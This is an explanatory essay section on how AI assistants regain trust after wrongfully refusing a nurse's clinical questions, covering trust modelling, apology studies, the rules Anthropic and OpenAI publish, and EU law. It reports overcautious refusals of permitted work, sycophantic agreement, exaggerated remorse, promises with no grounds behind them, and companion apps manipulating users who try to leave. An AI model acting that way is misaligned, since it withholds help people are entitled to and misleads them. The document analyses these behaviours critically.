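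On this evidence, the damage a broken promise does to trust depends partly on whether the promise looks like a lie. A colleague who promises to check the drug cupboard and forgets has been careless, but an assistant that writes "this won't happen again" when nothing about it has changed had no grounds for the promise. A user who realizes this may reasonably see the promise as closer to deception than to forgetfulness.

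Even a promise that succeeds can cause a problem. Esterwood says promises work by shifting people's attention from past to future behaviour, which encourages them to forget. But past behaviour is the evidence a user needs to judge an assistant. If the promise leads the nurse to disregard two refusals, her trust becomes less accurate unless something else has changed.

### Trust as a running count

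A simple model of trust treats it as a count of good and bad experiences. The nurse doesn't know how often the assistant responds properly to legitimate requests, so the model assigns a probability to every possible rate between 0 and 1. It does this with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), in which a acts like a count of proper responses and b like a count of wrongful refusals. What she expects of the next request is the distribution's mean:

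expected chance of a proper response = a ÷ (a + b)

Each proper response adds 1 to a, and each wrongful refusal adds 1 to b. Suppose she starts at Beta(8, 2), as if she had seen eight proper responses and two refusals. Her expectation is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.80. One wrongful refusal moves her to Beta(8, 3) and lowers her expectation to 0.73. If the assistant then helps after she clarifies, she moves to Beta(9, 3) and her expectation rises to 0.75. Three wrongful refusals in a row from the starting point would move her to Beta(8, 5), with an expectation of 0.62.

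People may give failures more weight than successes. The model can allow for this by adding more than 1 to b for each refusal. In the last column of the table, each refusal adds 3.

| | Equal weights | Refusals count triple |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One refusal | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| One refusal, then help | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Three refusals in a row | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Proper responses needed to make up for one refusal | 4 | 12 |
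| Proper responses needed to make up for three refusals | 12 | 36 |

The last two rows follow from a formula. She needs a ÷ b proper responses for every 1 added to b to return to her starting expectation, and here a ÷ b is 4. The higher her starting expectation, the more proper responses it takes to make up for a bad one. A nurse who started at Beta(9, 1) would need nine for every 1 added to b.

Counting each refusal three times also distorts a nurse's estimate of how often the assistant responds properly. If it does so 80% of the time, a nurse who weighs every response equally will eventually expect 80%, while one who triples the weight of refusals will settle at about 57%, however long she uses it. She may have good reason to mind refusals more than she values ordinary answers, but that justifies keeping a handbook nearby rather than overestimating how often refusals happen.

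The count has a weakness with repeated refusals. With equal weights, three in a row lower her expectation by 7, 6 and 5 percentage points, so each one matters less than the one before. In the calculation about lasting causes, however, the second refusal was a turning point. The results differ because the Beta model assumes one fixed rate for everything and doesn't represent causes. She can partly correct this by keeping a separate count for overdose questions, where she has less experience. If she starts that count at Beta(1.6, 0.4), which also has a mean of 0.80, three refusals lower the mean to 0.32, while her expectation for unit conversions can stay the same.

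### Comparing the model with measured trust

Webb and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which trust in a robot grew gradually and fell sharply after a mistake. This pattern can occur even if people weigh failures no more heavily than successes, because someone who expects good service learns little from getting it. At Beta(8, 2), for example, a proper response raises the nurse's expectation by about 2 percentage points, while a refusal lowers it by about 7.

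Players in the firefighting game had known the robot for only a few minutes, so the weaker starting belief, Beta(1.6, 0.4), suits them better. It starts at 0.80, falls to 0.53 after one refusal and returns to 0.80 after four proper responses. Trust among players who learned why the robot couldn't come followed a similar pattern, falling from about 8 out of 10 to below 5 and almost recovering within four more ratings. The match is close, but a trust rating isn't a probability, and a modeller can choose the starting belief to fit. Players who read only "I'm busy" saw the same later behaviour, but their trust recovered only partly. A model that counts events can't explain that gap because it doesn't include the effect of an explanation.

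*Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025) suggests slower recovery with a language model. The researchers, at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, showed 68 people the model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer was wrong. After each answer, participants rated their trust in the model and the reliability of that answer. They also had one of three aids: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or some control and a way to give feedback.

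Trust dropped at once and then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. The Beta model also predicts shrinking gains. But if participants started at Beta(8, 2), it predicts that five correct answers would restore trust to its level before the error by the eighth question. Trust actually recovered far more slowly than the ratings of individual answers, and participants expressed lasting distrust despite the later correct answers. Counting the error as three errors would delay full recovery to the eighteenth question, which seems closer to what participants described.

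The recovery did not differ between the three aids. Every participant had one of them, so the study can't show whether any was better than nothing. Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may damage trust permanently, but 20 questions are too few to establish that. The error was a false answer, which gives people more reason than a refusal does to doubt the next answer.

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, measured trust through two rounds of success, failure and apology. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks in one task and counted the remaining bricks in the other. After failing, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Average trust, shown in the table on a scale from 0 to 100, was 65.3 before the students worked with the robot.

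| Moment | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

The apology recovered 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Naderi and colleagues randomised the order of the tasks, so these figures compare kinds of work, not a first and second failure. The study had no group without an apology, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway.

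After the apology in the delivery task, ratings of the robot's warmth and communication rose from the mid-60s to the high 70s, while ratings of its competence and consistency rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. That is a sensible response, because the robot had been polite but had not yet done anything right. In the Beta model, an apology alone shouldn't change the count.

Age also seemed to matter. Trust fluctuated most among the 12 participants aged 18 to 24, and the trust they regained after the apology soon faded. The eight aged 25 to 30 kept their recovered trust. The ten over 30 gained less trust after successes but still lost a good deal after failures, and recovered only partially. These groups are far too small to justify tailoring apologies to age, and Naderi and colleagues call the patterns descriptive. Among the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots,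 trust fell further after the first apology. Similarly, in the warehouse experiment, promises were least effective with people who disliked working with robots.

All of these measurements come from single sessions. The nurse's two refusals were a week apart, but participants in these experiments didn't have a week to forget the first failure or complain about it to colleagues.

### What an assistant can promise

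A colleague can keep a promise to the nurse by remembering it and changing her own habits, but an assistant may be unable to do either. A new conversation normally starts without the text of earlier ones, unless the product has a memory feature that saves notes or searches old chats and the user has left it on. Talking to the nurse doesn't retrain the model. The company decides whether to use her conversation in later training and whether to change the filter.

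| Promise | What it takes to keep it | Who controls that |
|---|---|---|
| "For the rest of this chat, I'll treat your questions as clinical." | Her explanation stays in view, and no filter intervenes | The model, in part |
| "I'll remember that you work on a ward." | A saved note that the assistant reads next time | The company and the user's settings |
| "I'll report this mistake." | A working channel to people who read reports | The company |
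| "I won't refuse a question like this again." | A change to the training or the filter | The company |

Only the first promise is mostly about the model's own conduct, and even that one is risky. In Gondil's tests, models predicted their own refusals least accurately for borderline requests, the kind that lead to promises like this. The promise is also too broad, because the nurse might later ask something that working on a ward doesn't explain. "I'll take into account that you're asking about a patient" is easier to keep and leaves the assistant free to judge each request.

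A memory feature makes the second promise possible, but the assistant should be careful about what it saves. A note that she described herself as a ward nurse would give it some useful evidence in later conversations. A note to answer all her overdose questions would be a standing permission based on an unchecked claim, and it would still apply if someone else used her account or if she were in danger herself. If the memory feature is off, the assistant should tell her that she will need to mention the ward again, which is less pleasant to read than a promise but may prevent another refusal.

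An assistant can promise to refuse in a certain way more easily than it can promise not to refuse. For example, it can say "If I can't help with one of these, I'll tell you straight away and give you the poisons service's number" without having to predict which borderline requests it will refuse. The promise holds only for the current conversation, though, and a filter could still cut the reply short.

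A promise to fix the cause of a refusal has to come from whoever can fix it. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) used two different messages. In one, the robot blamed a smudged camera and added, "A staff member has cleaned the lens, so this won't happen again." In the other, it apologised and wrote only, "I'll make sure it doesn't happen again." The first message describes a completed repair, although a clean lens rules out only one cause of wrong deliveries. Some evidence suggests that such detail helps. Esterwood and Robert describe an earlier experiment in which a robot's promises restored trust when combined with an explanation, but not alone. However, explanations can also become less effective when refusals are frequent, as seemed to happen in Nahar and colleagues' experiment.

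A company that has changed its filter still can't honestly promise the nurse that she will never get another wrongful refusal. It could tell her that, in its tests, the old filter blocked 30 of every 100 clinical questions about overdoses and the new one blocked 2. She would then know roughly what to expect. One more refusal would be consistent with what the company told her, but three in a week would give her good reason to doubt it.

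## Over-reliance and manipulation in recovery

A company that has improved its filter can regain some of the nurse's trust by telling her so. But a company can also try to make her feel better about the assistant without changing anything. If this works, she will be more satisfied and may rely on the assistant more, though she has no better reason to. She is then likely to over-rely on it, accepting its answers or refusals when they are wrong.

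### Pleasing a refused user

Suppose the nurse writes after the second refusal that the assistant is useless and that she is going back to the handbook. The assistant could flatter her by saying, "You obviously know far more about this than I do." But it has read only a few lines from her, so it can't judge her skill. If she believes the compliment, she will think her judgment about the patient needs no checking.

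It could also exaggerate its remorse by writing that it is devastated to have let her patient down. A colleague who was that upset would take great care not to repeat the mistake, so she may conclude that another refusal is unlikely, even though nothing about the filter supports that conclusion.

Agreeing with whatever she says next is more dangerous. Suppose she had continued the earlier conversation about paracetamol by writing, "He feels fine, so he can wait until morning." An assistant trained to avoid annoying her again might reply that this sounds sensible. But feeling fine at first doesn't mean he can wait. She would then be wrong about her patient as well as about the assistant. Alnasser and colleagues found that models often apologise without changing their answer, whereas here the assistant would agree with her without a reason.

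An assistant can also drop its caution to make amends, which resembles the unsafe recovery that CarryOnBench measured. The nurse then concludes that the caution never had a purpose and that complaining removes it. She will probably complain the next time too, even when the warning is right.

Finally, the assistant could appeal to a relationship: "We've got through so many night shifts together." The nurse would take this to mean that the assistant has a personal stake in her and that opening the handbook would be disloyal. If its memory feature is off, the assistant has no record of those shifts.

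### Sycophancy, trust and judgment

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of a set of plainly bad actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the rates may not hold for assistants in late 2026.

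Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or disapproved. People whose side it took were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also had more trust in the model's ability and integrity, by a modest 6% to 9%, and were more inclined to use it again. In a related experiment, participants imagined being one of the Reddit posters whom the forum had condemned. They too trusted the flattering model more, although it was wrong by the forum's standard and calibrated trust would have favoured the disapproving one.

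These comparisons have no neutral group, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as agreement. So some of the difference could come from disapproval lowering trust and confidence rather than flattery raising them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral model, and its results suggest this explanation is partly right. Over three weeks, users of the sycophantic model were more certain of their views than users of a model that challenged them, but not significantly more than users of the neutral one. In a separate test with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make users blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did.

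The effects on where people turn for advice are clearer. The three-week study had 1,364 participants, and those in the AI groups discussed a personal matter with their assigned model every other day. By the end, people with the sycophantic model were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people. These effects are small, but many people use an assistant for much longer than three weeks.

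Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three models without labels and choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those people were more likely to say that their chosen model understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model were more likely to mention objective advice. In another of their experiments, users rated the sycophantic model higher than the neutral one for emotional support but no higher for information.

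None of these people had just been refused help. After a wrongful refusal, the assistant is a party to the dispute and the user is right, so it should agree with her about the refusal. The experiments are a warning against extending that agreement to her next claim, which may be wrong.

### Emotional tactics in companion apps

A user who writes "never mind, I'll look it up" after a wrongful refusal is saying goodbye, and some companion apps respond to goodbyes with manipulation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o hold short conversations with six companion apps and then say it was leaving. Five of the apps replied manipulatively to 37.4% of these farewells on average, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. The manipulative replies came after only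 four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship with the user.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got one of six replies. In a second, 1,137 other people read the same replies, except that the neutral one was plainer, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

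| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Curiosity ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 73.8 |

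All five tactics kept people talking. Curiosity worked best, keeping participants for an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 after a neutral goodbye. It was one of two tactics that did not significantly raise the intention to leave, although people still rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. In a third experiment, the curiosity message worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15, and it did not make people expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more.

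Many people who kept chatting after a manipulative reply were still trying to leave. In a sample of people who sent at least one more message after such a reply, 75.4% repeated that they were leaving, and 42.8% answered politely. One participant reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

These were AI companions, which companies design to encourage attachment, and the participants were paid and in no hurry. A company would have less reason to make an assistant for nurses plead with them. But the most effective tactic didn't depend on attachment and would fit easily into a recovery message. If the assistant answered the nurse's complaint with "Wait, there's something important I haven't told you", she would probably stay to find out what it was.

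### Following a robot that had failed

People may also keep relying on a machine when nobody has tried to repair their trust. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a room, then staged a fire. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some participants, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Once participants were in the right room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

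All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it perform poorly a few minutes before. In smaller follow-up tests, an experimenter told some people that the robot had broken down, and in other tests the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Even when it pointed to the dark room, most people did not leave by the safe way they knew.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. This would explain why people in earlier simulations, which lacked a realistic emergency, did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The participants were mostly students and may have suspected that the smoke was staged, in which case they would have seen no risk in following the robot. But the nurse faces the same kind of pressure at three in the morning. If she uses the assistant again after two refusals, the company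 can't conclude that its apology worked, because she might have come back without one.

A later experiment shows how easily a confident machine can change people's minds. In UC Merced's *Study*, people decided whether a briefly shown image had carried an enemy or an ally symbol, and a robot then agreed or disagreed. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time, although its advice was random. The robot rewarded them with remarks such as "Thank you for changing your mind." Knowing her own purpose wouldn't protect the nurse from this influence if the assistant disputed her reading of a patient's condition.

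Robinette and colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*). This suggests that an assistant trying to regain trust should tell the user where it is still unreliable.

### Why companies may reward the wrong repair

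Any of this can happen without developers intending it. In a common training method, people compare pairs of replies, the developer trains a second model to predict which reply they will prefer, and the assistant learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. People judge a reply when they read it, before they know its consequences. The nurse might well approve of "that sounds sensible" at three in the morning and learn only later that it was wrong. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, so training on such ratings would tend to teach flattery.

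In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. It later wrote that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that the incident led the company to reveal more about how it evaluates its models' behaviour.

Retention, the share of users who keep using a product, takes longer to measure than a rating but can mislead in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 refused users get a recovery that corrects the mistake and recommends a poisons service for urgent overdose questions, and another 1,000 get one that flatters them. If 600 of the first group and 650 of the second are still using the assistant a month later, a company that judged recoveries by retention would choose flattery, even if the extra 50 people who left the first group did so because they took good advice.

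The need to retain users discourages some bad behaviour, since pleading and pretended force made people in the companion experiments want to leave. The curiosity tactic did not, and users hardly object to it, so a company that watched both engagement and complaints would keep it and drop the other two. Competition may not help much either, since most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the sycophantic model when they could compare models.

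A company could reduce the problem by asking users for a rating days later, once they know how things turned out, and by scoring whether they contested wrongful refusals and accepted justified ones. This is more expensive than a thumbs-up button, and the users who reply may not be typical.

### What makes a repair manipulative

Philosophers disagree about what separates manipulation from honest persuasion. One common view is that manipulators bypass the other person's reason. That is true of subliminal images, but many manipulators work through reasoning, for example by presenting a misleading selection of facts. Appealing to emotion doesn't always bypass reason either, because alarm is an appropriate response to an untreated overdose.

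Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator considers faulty. His account explains why it is wrong to make innocent people feel guilty, but it is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear whether a model considers anything faulty.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that stays hidden from the person it affects. This definition fits the curiosity message, whose purpose is easy to miss. It fits "Please don't leave, I need you!" less well, because people rated that reply as manipulative even though its purpose is obvious.

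Moti Gorin and Michael Klenk have argued, in different ways, that manipulators are unconcerned with whether their influence gives the other person good reasons. This account suits AI best because it can apply whether or not the model intends to manipulate anyone. When training selects messages only for their effect, the selection doesn't depend on whether they give people good reasons.

Two tests for a repair follow from these accounts. The first, from Noggle, Gorin and Klenk, is whether the repair depends on the facts, so that the assistant would have written something different if the refusal had been justified or if the user's next claim had been false. The second, from the account of hidden influence, is whether the repair would still work if the user knew why the assistant or the company had chosen it.

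| Repair | Depends on the facts? | Works if she knows why? |
|---|---|---|
| "You hadn't said who took the tablets, and I should have asked." | Yes | Yes |
| "Before you go, the antidote works best early." | Yes | Yes |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | No | Probably not |
| "You obviously know far more than I do." | No | No |
| "I'm devastated that I let you down." | No | Probably not |
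| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | No | Perhaps, out of politeness |

The answers are based on the assumption that the assistant would write the last four to any user who was annoyed or leaving. The second and third rows begin with the same words, but in the second the assistant interrupts the user because she needs to know something.

A repair should pass both tests. The second test alone could miss the plea in the last row, which might keep a polite user even if she saw through it. A carefully chosen truth can pass the first test. Suppose the company tells the nurse that its new filter blocks only 2 in 100 clinical questions about overdoses, which is true, but leaves out that it blocks 40 in 100 when the patient is a child. The figure depends on the facts, but it would stop reassuring her if she knew that the company had picked it to reassure her.

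A developer can easily run the first test by replaying the same conversation with one fact changed, such as whether the user's claim about her patient is correct, and checking whether the recovery changes too. The second test is harder because people can know about an influence and still give in to it. When Cheng and colleagues told participants that a reply was written by an AI rather than a person, participants trusted it less, but it swayed their judgment just as much. A user who sees the label "written by AI" still doesn't learn that the same model would have sided with almost anyone, so a developer running a fair version of the test would have to tell her.

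### Courtesy

These tests might seem to count ordinary politeness as manipulation. A receptionist apologises to everyone for a delay, partly to keep customers happy, so the words hardly depend on the facts. If that isn't manipulation, it seems unfair to object when an assistant is kind to a nurse it has just let down.

The objection is correct about tone. People know that "sorry to keep you waiting" is a convention and don't take it as evidence that the next visit will be quicker, so it easily passes the second test. The first test matters for the parts of a repair that inform the user, such as who was right, how likely the mistake is to recur, or whether her patient can wait.

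Warmth and agreement also appear to have separate effects. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether a reply took the user's side and whether its tone was warm or machine-like. Taking the user's side changed how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but warmth had no significant effect on either. Tone did influence how much flattery changed people's trust in the model's integrity. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their three models the same instructions on tone, so warmth probably doesn't explain their results. An assistant can therefore be kind to the nurse and still tell her that the patient can't wait until morning.

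An assistant's warmth is harder to defend when it includes claims about feelings or loyalty, or when it depends on how likely the customer is to leave. If the assistant is brisk with a customer all night and becomes affectionate only when she mentions cancelling, she would probably like the affection less once she learned what triggered it.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

Both companies publish rules for their models that bear on these tactics. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) is an essay written mainly for the model. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the company's rules on 29 October 2026. These rules are organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).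 Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

Anthropic's constitution treats an unhelpful answer as having real downsides and never as automatically safe. The Decoder quotes its objection to "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". But the constitution does let Claude weigh legal and reputational harm to Anthropic, and an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from such harm as an aim. A nurse who is refused an answer could therefore reasonably suspect that the company's interests played a part. Under the constitution, Claude should also say when it is declining, even if it doesn't give its reasons, and should not present a weakened answer as its best. That rules out the undisclosed partial answers that people rated fairly well in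 Zheng and colleagues' survey.

OpenAI's current rules include a new subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what a user intends. This is relevant when a user explains herself after a refusal. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases, which would include the nurse's first question.

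Anthropic wants Claude to take ownership of its mistakes without excessive anxiety or self-punishment, so claiming to be devastated would go against that guidance. OpenAI wants its models to be honest and transparent, which includes being truthful about what they know and have done. The October revision dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, so the model probably has to judge how much remorse is appropriate.

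Both companies reject flattery and engagement for its own sake. Under the constitution, Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them. Its version of the second test is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. OpenAI's text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" but also warns against one that privately decides what someone really wants. The nurse's assistant would have to tell her that waiting until morning is dangerous and then leave the decision to her.

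A model may not follow its developer's published rules, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short of its constitution. In 2025, *SpecEval* tested 16 models against their developers' rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on an earlier constitution, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's models tended to do better at avoiding judgmental refusals. The models and the rules have changed since then.

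### The European Union's ban on manipulative techniques

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban with a similar harm condition covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

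The ban applies if distortion is either the aim or the effect, so a company can't escape it just by showing that it didn't mean to distort anyone's choices. Harm to someone other than the user also counts. If an assistant deceived the nurse into leaving her patient untreated, the harm would clearly be serious enough. It is less clear whether a habit of agreeing is a "purposefully manipulative" technique if nobody designed it and the model learned it from users' ratings.

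Most of the tactics in this section probably fall below the harm threshold. A curiosity message that takes up 80 seconds of a user's time is unlikely to meet it, and so is flattery that persuades her to keep a subscription another month. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The EU's older law on unfair commercial practices does not require significant harm, and it could apply if a company kept the nurse as a paying customer by falsely telling her that it had fixed the filter.
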